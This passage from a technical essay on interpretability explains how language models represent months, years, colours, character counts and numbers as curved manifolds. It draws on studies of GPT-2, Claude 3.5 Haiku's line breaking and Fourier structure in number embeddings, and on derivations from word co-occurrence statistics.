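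Other loops stretch unevenly. One example is the saddle-shaped loop (cos θ, sin θ, 0.5·cos 2θ), with the months 30° apart and every point scaled to length 1. The lengths of short steps are multiplied by 0.89 near January and by 1.41 halfway between February and March. This loop is homeomorphic to the circle of months, but no single function g fits it, so it isn't isometric to a year with evenly spaced months.

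The theorem is not useful for atomic or tree-like features, because their values are separate points with no continuous path between them. To apply it to weekdays or months, we again have to treat them as samples from something continuous.

### Colours, years and dates

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on three concepts. For colours and dates, they used text-embedding-3-large, an OpenAI model that turns a whole text into a single vector of 3,072 numbers. The dates were plain strings such as "1st January". The colour prompts had the form "The color of the object is <color>. What color is the object?", with colour names from an online survey by the webcomic XKCD. The researchers removed dull and very bright colours, names that didn't clearly refer to a colour, such as fruits and gemstones, and some further outliers.

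To study how GPT-2 small represents years, Modell and colleagues used activations from layer 7. They kept the part that Engels and colleagues had reconstructed from the SAE atoms for twentieth-century years, and scaled each vector to length 1. Engels and colleagues had described the years as a circle, but Modell and colleagues saw a single bending curve in three dimensions, more like a timeline.

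To measure distance along a manifold, they built a *neighbour graph*. They linked each point to its K nearest points, gave each link its straight-line length, and defined the distance between two points as the length of the shortest route through the links. They chose the smallest K that kept the graph connected, which was 10 for the points representing years. Ranking the years by their graph distance from the average point for 1900 almost exactly reproduced their true order, with a Spearman rank correlation above 0.99 and a Kendall rank correlation of 0.97.

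They plotted distances along the manifold against differences in years and found no regular linear relationship. Recent years were further apart than early ones. They then replaced the year with log(2019 − year), because OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910. Distances along the manifold had a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with distances on this scale. Cosine similarity also decreased with squared distance near zero. Chatterjee's coefficient, which is 1 when one quantity is an exact function of another, was 0.84.

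The dates fit the hypothesis without any change of scale. The Pearson correlation was 0.97 with distance measured around a 365-day circle. Cosine similarity didn't follow this distance for dates far apart, but the hypothesis only covers short distances.

Modell and colleagues consider isometry only weakly plausible for colours. The embeddings still form a loop in the order of the colour wheel, through red, purple, blue, green, yellow and orange. This loop fits a cycle of hues better than a scale of wavelengths, which would put red and violet at opposite ends of a line.

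### Choosing the right distance

The correlation of 0.99 in the test on years is weaker evidence than it seems, because Modell and colleagues adopted the logarithmic scale after the plain one had failed on the same data. Any curve of finite length passes the test if the distance between two values is defined as the length of the curve between them. A match is therefore informative only if the distance is simple and has some justification besides the fit. The logarithmic scale is simple, and the release date is a sensible reference point, but the scale still needs support from other data.

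The correlation can also be high when the scale is wrong. If GPT-2 spaced the years exactly according to log(2019 − year), distances in plain years would still have a correlation of about 0.93 with distances along the manifold. The shape of the scatter plot is therefore better evidence against the plain scale than a correlation coefficient.

Some independent support comes from Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*. They asked twelve language models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, a million pairs in all, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then compared the ratings with three distances:

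- the difference between the logarithms of the years
- the number of digits one would have to edit to turn one year into the other
- the difference between the logarithms of the two years' distances from 2025, or the sum of those logarithms if the years lie on opposite sides of 2025

For past years, the distance with a reference point has the same form as the scale for GPT-2, with 2025 in place of 2019. This distance predicted the ratings best in most of the models. When the prompts called the same figures numbers instead of years, the plain logarithmic distance predicted them best for most models. Li and colleagues also found that years in the distant past and future were crowded together in three embedding models, including text-embedding-3-large.

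This makes the logarithmic scale more believable but doesn't confirm it for GPT-2. Li and colleagues fixed the reference year at 2025 instead of estimating it. A separate method suggested reference years between 2010 and 2024 for the five models that had a relatively clear one. But scales with reference years of 2019 and 2025 are hard to tell apart over the twentieth century. The pattern was also clearer in larger models, and GPT-2 small is much smaller than any of the twelve models.

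Comparing several plausible distances on the same data is a better test than trying one at a time. Sansford and colleagues did this with recordings of about 150 grid cells in a rat's brain. These neurons fire at regularly repeating places as the animal moves around. Earlier research had found that their joint activity lies on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Sansford and colleagues compared distances along that surface with three distances between the rat's positions:

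- The straight-line distance in the square enclosure.
- The distance within one rhombus-shaped tile, after moving all positions to the matching places in that tile, because the firing pattern repeats from tile to tile.
- The same distance with wrap-around, so that a path leaving through one edge of the tile comes back in through the opposite edge.

The wrap-around distance clearly gave the best linear fit. It is also the only one of the three that makes the tile topologically a torus, which was a reason to prefer it before looking at the distances.

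Another option is to compare distances between the model's activations with distances between its outputs, without choosing a distance for the concept. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. For each correct answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28 and, separately, the model's output probabilities. They then fitted a smooth curve through each set of averages and compared distances along the two curves. They ran similar tests for months, letters and ages. The last column uses straight-line distances between activations instead of distances along the activation curve.

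| Concept | Correlation, along the activation curve | Correlation, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Distance along the curve is clearly the better measure, especially for ages. But the weekday result is based on only 21 pairs of days. Layer 28 is also near the end of a 32-layer model, where we would expect activations to resemble the output. And a match with the outputs doesn't show that either curve has the spacing a person would give the concept.

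The right distance is often unclear. Modell and colleagues acknowledge that their approach requires a reasonable first guess, which is hard to make for a concept such as emotion, and that testing guesses by hand won't scale to many features. They mention learning the distance from data as an unexplored alternative. A follow-up paper, *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026), defines a concept without distances, as only a topological space, which specifies which values are close to each other but not how far apart they are. Compactness appears only in a footnote, as an example of a condition that makes the manifold topologically equivalent to the concept.

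### From scattered points to a curve

Modell and colleagues' positive results describe only a selected part of each representation. The colours and dates plausibly matched simple circles only after the researchers projected them onto the first few principal components. The years needed no such projection, but the SAE had already reduced them to a few dimensions.

Modell and colleagues doubt that the remaining components are just noise, because they often show clear structure. They think it more likely that the model represents similarities that a circle doesn't capture. For example, "3rd March" and "3rd April" share a day number, which may make their embeddings similar in a way that a yearly circle leaves out. The model may also use distances that match no human understanding of the concept.

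The neighbour graph can also be badly wrong. If twelve months are evenly spaced on the four-dimensional loop described above, neighbouring months are 1.06 apart in a straight line, and months four steps apart are only slightly further apart, at 1.22. With K = 2, the graph links each month to its calendar neighbours, and the route from January to May has length 4.26. With K = 4, it also links January directly to May, and the distance drops to 1.22. Modell and colleagues report that such *short-circuits* can cause enormous errors and that researchers often have to remove links by hand. The choice of which links to remove could also affect the result.

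Ordinary noise distorts the distances too. In a simple model of noisy data, it adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, so short links grow proportionally more than long ones. For this reason, Sansford and colleagues don't require the straight line in their test to pass through zero. Wurgaft and colleagues fit smooth curves, which are less vulnerable to both problems because averaging removes much of the noise and there are no links to jump across a loop. However, the researcher has to know which value each activation stands for and which kind of curve to fit.

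### What the theory assumes

In the 2025 paper, Modell and colleagues assume a continuous map from values to vectors and a local link between similarity and distance, and prove that the geometry is preserved under those conditions. The proof doesn't involve next-token prediction, and the paper doesn't explain how training produces manifolds, despite the word "origins" in its title. A model could satisfy the correspondence hypothesis with any spacing of the values, and the theory doesn't predict which spacing training should favour.

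The older statistical model from Whiteley and colleagues assumes less. Each data point has a hidden value, and each of its many measurements is a random function of that value plus noise. They prove, rather than assume, that the principal component scores gather around a manifold when there are many data points and many more measurements per point than data points. Sansford and colleagues later weakened the condition on the number of measurements. They require only that the number of independent directions in which the data vary be large compared with the logarithm of the number of data points. This suits language models better, since researchers can easily collect more activations than an activation has dimensions.

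The model treats the measured numbers as independent random functions of the hidden value, which is a strong assumption for the entries of an activation because training adjusts them together. Even in this model, distances match only with further assumptions about how the random functions vary.

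## Why a one-dimensional concept takes up several dimensions

The counts, dates and years that researchers have examined in language models lie on curves that bend through several dimensions, although a straight line could represent every value of a quantity such as the number of characters in a line of text. Modell and colleagues suggest that this bending lets a weighted sum of the coordinates compute more functions of a concept, and simple algebra supports this.

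### What a weighted sum can read from a curve

Let φ(z) be the point that represents the value z, with coordinates φ₁(z), φ₂(z) and so on. A linear map computes

w₁φ₁(z) + w₂φ₂(z) + … + c

so it can produce any combination of the coordinate functions, plus a constant, and nothing else. These combinations are the *readable functions* of z. On a straight line every coordinate has the form a + bz, and so does every weighted sum. Apart from scale and offset, the only readable function is z itself.

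Suppose that z is a character count divided by 100, and that a later layer needs to detect whether the count is near 40. On a straight line, a threshold on a weighted sum can separate high counts from low ones, but it can't pick out a stretch in the middle. Now bend the line into the curve (1, z, z²). The weights −0.15, 0.8 and −1 give

−0.15 + 0.8z − z² = 0.01 − (z − 0.4)²

which is positive for counts between 30 and 50 and negative everywhere else. Geometrically, a threshold on a weighted sum is a flat cut through the space. A flat cut crosses a straight line at most once, but it can cross this curve twice and leave the middle stretch alone on one side. Detecting "near 40 or near 80" takes four crossings, so the curve would also need coordinates for z³ and z⁴.

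The theory of Modell and colleagues uses vectors of length 1, so they add a coordinate that adjusts the length and puts such curves on a sphere. For the quadratic example, the curve could be (b, ½, ½z, ½z²) with b = √(1 − ¼(1 + z² + z⁴)), and doubling the weights reads out the same bump. In general, making all polynomials up to degree p readable takes p + 2 dimensions in their construction. If only z itself had to be readable, an arc in a plane would be enough.

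Noise can make a function unusable in practice even if it is readable in principle. The bump above rises only 0.01 over its threshold. Independent noise of 0.01 in the z and z² coordinates of the original curve would typically shift the weighted sum by about 0.013, enough to hide the peak. A reliable detector needs a sharper bump, which requires a curve that bends more.

Modell and colleagues call it a "sensible working hypothesis" that networks arrange their representations to make many functions of a concept readable, but they don't test it. Modell's later probe learns from data which functions are readable, so it could help test this hypothesis.

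### A toy model of resolution

If a model had unlimited dimensions, it could give each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction, and every function of the count would be readable. Because activation space also has to hold many other features, what matters is how finely the model needs to distinguish values and how few dimensions it can use to do so.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) contains an early attempt to answer this question, a "Feature Manifold Toy Model" by Chris Olah and Josh Batson. A puzzle from image models prompted their work. The model that Nick Cammarata, Olah and others studied in *Curve Detectors* used about ten neurons to represent the orientation of a curved line, with each neuron responding to its own range of orientations. Two neurons would have been enough, because they could record the sine and cosine of the line's angle.

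Olah and Batson took the small network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which compresses a list of features and rebuilds it through a ReLU. Instead of independent features, they arranged a large number of features evenly around a circle. Each training example has a random angle θ and a random strength m. The feature at angle φ then has the value

x = m·cos((φ − θ)/ℓ) if φ is within ℓ·90° of θ, and 0 otherwise

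The *length scale* ℓ sets how precisely the network has to locate θ. Each example activates the features on half the circle when ℓ = 1, but only those within 30° of θ when ℓ = 1/3.

For ℓ = 1, two dimensions are enough, because the network can store (m·cos θ, m·sin θ). The dot product with (cos φ, sin φ) is m·cos(φ − θ), and the ReLU sets the negative half to zero, which gives exactly the required value. For ℓ = 1/3, this readout is too broad, because it stays positive out to 90°. Subtracting a constant before the ReLU would narrow it, but the width would then depend on the strength m, so no constant works for every example, and the network needs more dimensions for finer resolution.

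The note reports "emergent discretization", in which a continuous manifold breaks up into discrete units, and speculates that this may be what people mean by features. The results were extremely preliminary, and the discrete pattern at the smallest length scale may have been a failure of training. Anthropic asked readers to treat the whole collection like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

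Two years later, the same research group found a large model that has to solve this kind of problem. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, such as old emails, source code and court rulings. Haiku receives tokens, with no information about how many characters each one contains. To predict a line break, it has to work out the line width, the number of characters already on the current line and whether the next word fits.

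The researchers took ordinary prose, removed its line breaks and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width. Their main example is a passage with an implied width of 50 characters. Its last line ends with "also called" at 42 characters, and the continuation " aluminum." would add ten more and exceed the width. Haiku gives a line break a probability of 0.79.

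A linear regression on the activations after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985. The regression finds only one function that can be read linearly from the activations, and a strongly bent curve can have that function along with many others. The high R² is therefore not enough to show that the model represents the count along a single direction.

The researchers traced the curve by averaging Haiku's layer-2 activations separately for each count from 1 to 150. The first six principal components of these averages contain 95% of their variance, so the curve, though intrinsically one-dimensional, lies to a good approximation in a six-dimensional space. It resembles a helix in the first three components and twists in a more complicated way in the next three.

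The researchers found the same curve in a dictionary of 10 million atoms from a *crosscoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Ten of these atoms respond to the character count, each over its own range. In the aluminium example, one atom fires between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. For most counts, two of the ten are active, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. Reconstructions from only these ten atoms follow the curve closely, with slight kinks near the atoms.

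Dictionaries of other sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges, which suggests that the division isn't arbitrary. However, three atoms share the range from roughly 20 to 45 characters. One fires there at every line width, another mostly when lines are long, and the third mostly near the end of a line.

The SAE atoms helped Gurnee and colleagues discover the mechanism. They had first tried probes and interventions alone, and made little progress because they hadn't known to treat line width and character count as separate quantities. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-wrapping setup in models with public weights and also found SAE atoms with hill-shaped responses to position. Automatically generated descriptions of these atoms often missed their role in counting. Larger models weren't necessarily better at placing line breaks.

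### Why the curve ripples

As the counts for two points on the count curve move apart, the cosine similarity between the points falls below zero, rises above it again and then drops once more. Gurnee and colleagues call this *ringing*, a term from signal processing, and show that it results from representing a sharp pattern of similarity in few dimensions.

Suppose the ideal code made each value's vector similar to those of its near neighbours and perpendicular to all others. With 150 values, this is easy in 150 dimensions. The best approximation in k dimensions keeps the k eigenvectors of the similarity matrix with the largest eigenvalues. If the values lie on a circle, these eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves, and the ones kept are the strongest terms in the Fourier series of the similarity pattern.

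An idealised case in five dimensions shows the effect. Give each angle θ the coordinates

(1, √2·cos θ, √2·sin θ, √2·cos 2θ, √2·sin 2θ)/√5

Two points an angle s apart then have similarity (1 + 2cos s + 2cos 2s)/5. This falls from 1 at s = 0 to 0 at 72°, reaches its minimum of −0.25 at about 104°, returns to 0 at 144° and rises to 0.2 at 180°. On an ordinary circle in a plane, similarity doesn't reach 0 until 90°. The extra dimensions make nearby values easier to tell apart, but they also create unwanted similarities between more distant values. In a three-dimensional plot, the same effect appears as ripples in the curve.

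Haiku's count curve is close to such a construction. Sine and cosine waves explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, even though the waves don't capture how the ranges widen at higher counts. As this account predicts, the ringing grows as the representation sharpens from layer to layer.

The researchers also produced ripples in a simple physical simulation. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six-dimensional space, with each point attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by all the others. The points settled into a rippled loop. On a sphere in three dimensions, the loop looked like the seam of a baseball and resembled the loops of colours and dates that Modell and colleagues plotted. The codes for row and column numbers in Haiku's activations on tables have the same shape.

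A straight line would represent counts poorly because of noise and normalisation. A transformer regularly rescales its activations, so their direction matters more than their magnitude. Seen from the origin, even an infinitely long straight line covers at most 180°, which would leave an average of 1.2° between neighbouring counts. A curve that winds through six dimensions can be much longer without any of its points having an unusually large norm.

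The ripples are optimal only for the similarities that Gurnee and colleagues decided the ideal code should have. Their simulation shows what happens if a model needs those similarities, but it doesn't show that Haiku's training rewarded them.

### Sliding one curve along another

The resolution argument omits a property that line breaking depends on. At each line break, Haiku stores the width of the finished line on a second curve much like the first. It then has to compare the current count with that width.

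The comparison happens in an *attention head*, a part of the transformer that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix and each earlier activation by another, and the dot products of the results determine how much weight each earlier token gets. Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose matrices rotate the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These *boundary heads* give most weight to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

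A circle shows how this can work for every width at once. If each character corresponds to 2°, a count of 45 sits at 90° and a width of 50 at 100°. Rotating all the counts by 10° moves the count of 45 onto the width of 50. The same rotation moves a count of 95, at 190°, onto a width of 100, at 200°. A single fixed matrix therefore detects "five characters left" for both widths.

With one dimension, a linear map could only stretch or shift the character count, and the dot product of the count and the line width would be ordinary multiplication. A count of 45 would give 2,250 for a line width of 50 and 4,500 for a width of 100, even though the second line has 55 characters left. No threshold on this product detects the end of a line at every width.

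The circle is enough for the rotation, but its similarity peak is broad, with a value of 0.77 even twenty characters from the best match. At the same distance on the five-dimensional loop above, the similarity is 0.58. A linear map can also slide that loop along itself by turning the second pair of waves through twice the angle of the first. Linear maps generally can't do this for the rippled loops from the physical simulation. So a high-curvature code isn't necessarily useful, and requiring that a linear map can slide the curve along itself limits the possible shapes.

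Even then, one boundary head can't measure the remaining characters precisely enough. The first head described gives similar outputs when 5 characters remain and when 17 do. Haiku combines about three heads with different offsets. Each head's output is nearly a straight line, but together they trace a curve along which the numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced. Two principal components capture 92% of this curve's variance. The curve covers fewer than 40 values instead of 150, so it makes sense that it needs fewer dimensions.

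In the model's late layers, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word are represented in almost perpendicular subspaces. If i characters remain and the word has j, the word fits when i − j ≥ 0, and a flat boundary in the combined space can separate the words that fit from those that don't. When the researchers tested such a boundary on real text, it scored a randomly chosen position with a line break higher than one without in 91% of comparisons. Some of the errors occur because Haiku's prediction of the next word is uncertain.

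Haiku also builds the count curve out of nearly straight pieces. Five heads in the first layer each roughly estimate the character count by assuming about four characters for each token since the last line break, then adjust for long and short words. One of them attends only to the line break for about the first four tokens, then spreads its attention over the preceding four to eight tokens. The sum of the five outputs predicts the count with an R² of 0.93. Adding six more heads, mostly from the next layer, raises this to 0.97.

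### Changing the count

To test whether Haiku uses these curves, Gurnee and colleagues changed them. In one experiment, they set the count subspace to zero in a single early layer. Haiku's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. For comparison, they also removed a random subspace of the same size.

The other experiment changed the count without deleting it. At the end of the aluminium passage, the researchers subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for a different count:

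new activation = old activation − average(42) + average(c)

They did this in three neighbouring early layers and also adjusted the preceding token so that the two counts stayed consistent. Changing only the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether Haiku broke the line. A similar swap in the two-dimensional subspace for remaining characters also controlled the prediction.

These averages contain more than the character count. Lines with more characters usually have more tokens, for instance, so a swap may change both. The researchers also tried the swaps on only one passage. But they had other evidence, because their account of the heads led them to a new way of making the model fail. They noticed that some counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but in records of code changes attend instead to the characters "@@", where it might make sense to restart the count.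 Inserting "@@" into the aluminium passage drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction.

They then tried 180 two-character strings. With most of them, a line break remained Haiku's top prediction. The few that seriously disrupted this prediction were mainly code symbols and delimiters, and the disruption correlated with how far a string diverted the heads' attention.

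The study leaves parts of the behaviour unexplained, including how Haiku combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width and how it handles words that span several tokens.

### Numbers on circles and helices

A similar geometry appeared earlier in models that do arithmetic. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113, in which sums start again from 0 after 112, like hours on a clock. The network represented the numbers as points on circles and added them by rotation.

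If a and b sit at the angles α and β, their sum sits at α + β, and

cos(α + β) = cos α·cos β − sin α·sin β

Adding two numbers on a circle is harder than what a boundary head does. A fixed matrix can rotate a circle by a fixed amount, but here the amount depends on the other number, so the network has to multiply coordinates from the two inputs. The circle reduces addition to a few of these products, but a linear map still can't recover the sum from the two numbers' coordinates.

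Ordinary integers don't start again at 113 or anywhere else. One way to represent them is a helix, for example

(n, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10))

in which the first coordinate gives the rough size and the angle gives the last digit. Take 27 + 15. The angles are 252° and 180°, and their sum, 432°, is the same as 72°, the angle for a last digit of 2. If the size coordinate puts the answer somewhere around 40, the answer is 42. Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in 2025 that language models add with trigonometry of this kind, on numbers arranged in a helix. Helices aren't specific to arithmetic, however. According to *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Yedidia found in 2023 that the vectors GPT-2 learns for the positions of tokens also form one.

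A common way to look for such structure is a Fourier transform across the numbers. If E(n) is the *embedding* of n, the vector that the model looks up for that token, then

F(T) = (1/√N)·Σ E(n)·(cos(2πn/T) − i·sin(2πn/T))

is large when the entries of the embeddings rise and fall with period T. Researchers have often taken a spike at T = 10 as a sign that a model has learned something about last digits. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, show that this doesn't follow.

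Their counterexample gives each number a single coordinate:

E(n) = 5·(last digit) + B·(the number without its last digit)

With B = 0.03 and numbers up to 999, numbers ending in 3 map to values between 15 and 18, and those ending in 4 start at 20, so a linear classifier can recover the last digit almost perfectly. With B = 31, numbers ending in 3 map to values between 15 and 3,084, mixed in with all the others, and the classifier does barely better than guessing. The Fourier power at period 10 is the same in both cases because it depends on how far apart the averages of the ten last-digit groups are, not on how widely each group is spread.

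The same thing happens in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained several models of up to about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text, using a tokenizer with one token for every number from 0 to 999. They scored linear classifiers with Cohen's κ, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect accuracy. The classifier for a transformer scored 85% on last digits, meaning it got about 87% of them right. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, had more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer, but its classifier scored about 0%. Even the counts of each number in the training text have Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

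### When training makes last digits readable

Fu and colleagues altered the training data and kept the transformer the same to find out which properties of text produce readable digits. The Fourier spikes persisted through every change, but the scores for last digits did not.

| Training data | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers visible to one another | 77.2% |
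| Text cut into pieces of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| No number visible to any other number | 45.0% |
| Text cut into pieces of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers replaced by runs of numbers from other documents | 28.8% |
| Each number replaced at random, with overall frequencies unchanged | about 0% |

The words around a number, the other numbers nearby and the length of the context all contribute. Architecture also matters. Adding residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, raised the LSTM's score for last digits from about 0% to 39%. The *optimizer*, the algorithm that updates the weights during training, made a smaller difference, and no optimizer was consistently better. The transformer scored 85.4% with Muon and 72.1% with AdamW, but Mamba-2, a newer recurrent design, did slightly better with AdamW.

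Models trained only on addition behaved differently. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into chunks of three. With both optimizers, the Fourier spectrum had sharp spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, and the scores for those periods were almost perfect. But when every number and every sum fit in one token, the scores stayed near chance, and the spectrum varied with the optimizer and the random seed.

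Splitting numbers into chunks of up to three digits pushes the model towards codes that wrap around. To add 1,600 and 2,700, for example, the tokenizer splits the first number into 1 and 600 and the second into 2 and 700. The last chunk of the answer is 300, because 600 + 700 = 1,300 and the thousand carries over. Each chunk of the answer is therefore a sum modulo 1,000, apart from any carry from the chunk to its right. If each number is instead a single token and no sum exceeds 999, nothing wraps around, so the examples fit addition modulo 1,000 and modulo 1,111 equally well.

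A comparison on six-digit addition supports this. The model learned the periodic structure when the tokenizer split numbers into three-digit chunks, but not when it gave most six-digit numbers a single token. The optimizer and the seed thus decide the outcome mainly when the task doesn't determine how the model represents numbers. A model can evidently learn addition without readable classes for periods 2, 5 or 10 in its embeddings. With AdamW, one of the two single-token runs had no such classes but still learned to add numbers it hadn't seen, after first memorising its training examples.

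The periods also depend on the number base. Training on sums in base 15 gave readable classes modulo 3, 5 and 15, but training in base 16 gave none. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 are products of two numbers with no common factor, so a sum modulo 10 can be split into smaller sums modulo 2 and modulo 5, whereas a sum modulo 16 can't be split this way. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only three bases. It also isn't obvious why the model trained in base 16 didn't make odd and even answers distinguishable, since a sum in base 16 determines that too.

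### Useful curves and the reasons they form

The evidence that a model uses the representation is much stronger for character counts than for the number codes in Fu and colleagues' *Convergent Evolution*. When Gurnee and colleagues changed the count inside Haiku, its output changed. Fu and colleagues mostly measured what a classifier can recover from embeddings. Their closest test of use compared how quickly two pretrained transformers learned to add. The one pretrained on the original text learned faster than the one pretrained on text with its numbers randomly replaced. But random replacement removes almost everything a model can learn about numbers from text, so the faster learning may have had causes other than the number codes.

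Neither study settles why training produces curved codes. A curve may be useful to a finished model without having formed for that reason. Gurnee and colleagues examined a single trained model, so they couldn't vary how much fixed-width text it had seen or how precisely it needed to count. Fu and colleagues did vary the training, and their results suggest that similar codes can have two origins. In the addition experiments, the codes arose from the demands of the task. In ordinary text, word frequencies alone produced the spikes, while readable digits depended on which words and numbers occur together.

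Character counts are harder to explain from word statistics, because the running count never appears in the text as a word. Haiku has to compute it from token lengths, and several attention heads together produce its shape, which makes a computational origin more plausible. Months, weekdays and years do appear as words, so co-occurrence patterns may be enough to produce their circles and ripples, whether or not any later layer needs the extra dimensions.

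## How word statistics produce circles and rippled curves

In ordinary text, "January" appears near "February" more often than near "August". *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that such regularities are enough to produce the loops of months and the rippled curves of years in simple word-embedding models. It argues that they also shape the representations in large language models. The derivation uses only counts of which words appear near each other and doesn't involve arithmetic, line breaks or any other task that a curved code might make easier.

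### From word pairs to vectors

A word-embedding model such as word2vec gives each word one fixed vector, whatever the context. It learns the vectors from *co-occurrence*, which is how often two words appear within a short distance of each other. Let P(i, j) be the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of i and j, and let P(i) be the probability of word i on its own. If two words had nothing to do with each other, P(i, j) would equal P(i)·P(j). The matrix M* measures the departure from this:

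M*(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)·P(j)) / (½·(P(i, j) + P(i)·P(j)))

Unrelated words get an entry of 0. Words that co-occur three times as often as chance get 1, and words that co-occur a third as often get −1. All entries lie between −2 and 2. For moderate values, M* is very close to the logarithm of P(i, j)/(P(i)·P(j)), an older measure called *pointwise mutual information*. For example, when the ratio is 3, M* is 1 and the logarithm is 1.10.

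Training pulls together the vectors of words that often co-occur and pushes other pairs apart. Karkada, Simon, Bahri and DeWeese showed in 2025 that word2vec's training is approximately the same as making

‖WWᵀ − M*‖²

as small as possible, where W has one row per word. In other words, the dot product of two word vectors should match the corresponding entry of M*. With thousands of words and far fewer dimensions, the match can't be perfect. The best fit with d dimensions uses the d *eigenvectors* of M* with the largest positive eigenvalues. An eigenvector here is a list of numbers, one per word, that M* only multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue. Each coordinate of the embedding is one eigenvector times the square root of its eigenvalue.

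If there are enough dimensions to reproduce M* exactly, the dot product of two months' vectors equals their entry in M*. We can then find the shape of the months from a 12-by-12 matrix and ignore the rest of the vocabulary.

### Why the months form a loop

The central assumption is *translation symmetry*, which means that the entry for two months depends only on the gap between them. January and February should then have the same entry as November and December. A case with four seasons shows what follows. Suppose that M* has these made-up values:

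| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The matrix is *circulant*, meaning that each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front. Multiplying it by the list (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0.9, 0, −0.9, 0), so this list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) has the same eigenvalue, and (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 0.3. The remaining eigenvector, (1, 1, 1, 1), has the same entry for every season, and PCA removes it by subtracting the average.

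Scaling each eigenvector to length 1 and multiplying by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the embedding:

winter = (0.67, 0, 0.27), spring = (0, 0.67, −0.27)

summer = (−0.67, 0, 0.27), autumn = (0, −0.67, −0.27)

The seasons are evenly spaced around a circle when seen from above, but their heights alternate between high and low, forming the saddle shape that researchers found for the months in language models.

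The argument for twelve months is the same. Number the months j from 0 to 11, write C(a) for the entry of two months a apart, and try the list cos(30°·n·j) for some whole number n. Multiplying it by the matrix gives, for month j,

Σ C(a)·cos(30°·n·(j + a)) = cos(30°·n·j) · Σ C(a)·cos(30°·n·a)

where both sums run over the twelve possible gaps a. The equation holds because C is the same forwards and backwards in time, which makes the sine terms cancel. The sum on the right doesn't depend on j, so it is the eigenvalue. The matching sine list has the same eigenvalue, and the two lists together place the months on a circle that they go round n times a year. Stacking these circles gives the whole embedding, up to a common factor:

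(a₁·cos θ, a₁·sin θ, a₂·cos 2θ, a₂·sin 2θ, a₃·cos 3θ, …)

Here θ is the month's angle, and each amplitude is the square root of an eigenvalue. The first pair traces the circle, and the later pairs, the *harmonics*, add the ripples. Symmetry alone determines the shapes of these waves, but their amplitudes depend on how co-occurrence falls as the gap between months grows.

### How large the ripples are

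In Wikipedia, co-occurrence between months falls roughly exponentially with the gap. Karkada and colleagues let the year run from −1 to 1 and model the fall as exp(−gap/σ). They also add a term for each longer way round, since "January" near "April" may refer to the next January or the one before. With many evenly spaced points, the amplitudes become

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

When σ = 0.5, or three months, a₁ = √(1/3.47) ≈ 0.54, a₂ = √(1/10.87) ≈ 0.30 and a₃ = √(1/23.2) ≈ 0.21. The exact formula for twelve points gives slightly larger values of 0.55, 0.32 and 0.23. In the limit of many points, the first circle accounts for only 54% of the variance, so a flat plot would hide almost half of it.

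A steeper fall makes the curve more rippled. With σ = 0.1, or about 18 days, the first three amplitudes are similar, at 0.43, 0.38 and 0.33. The text sets this length scale, whereas the task set a similar one in Olah and Batson's toy model.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the character-count curve with similar mathematics, but they choose their similarity matrix themselves. Karkada and colleagues measure theirs in a corpus, and the ripples follow from that matrix whether or not the ripples also help a model compute.

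### Sequences with two ends

Years don't wrap around, so their matrix isn't circulant even if co-occurrence depends only on the gap. If co-occurrence falls exponentially with the gap, there is still an exact solution when the points are dense. The eigenvectors become functions φ(x) that, apart from a constant offset in some of them, satisfy φ″ = −k²φ. This is the equation of a vibrating spring, so the solutions are again sines and cosines. Conditions at the two ends determine the possible values of k, which for the sine waves must satisfy tan k = −σk. The amplitude formula stays the same, with k in place of πn.

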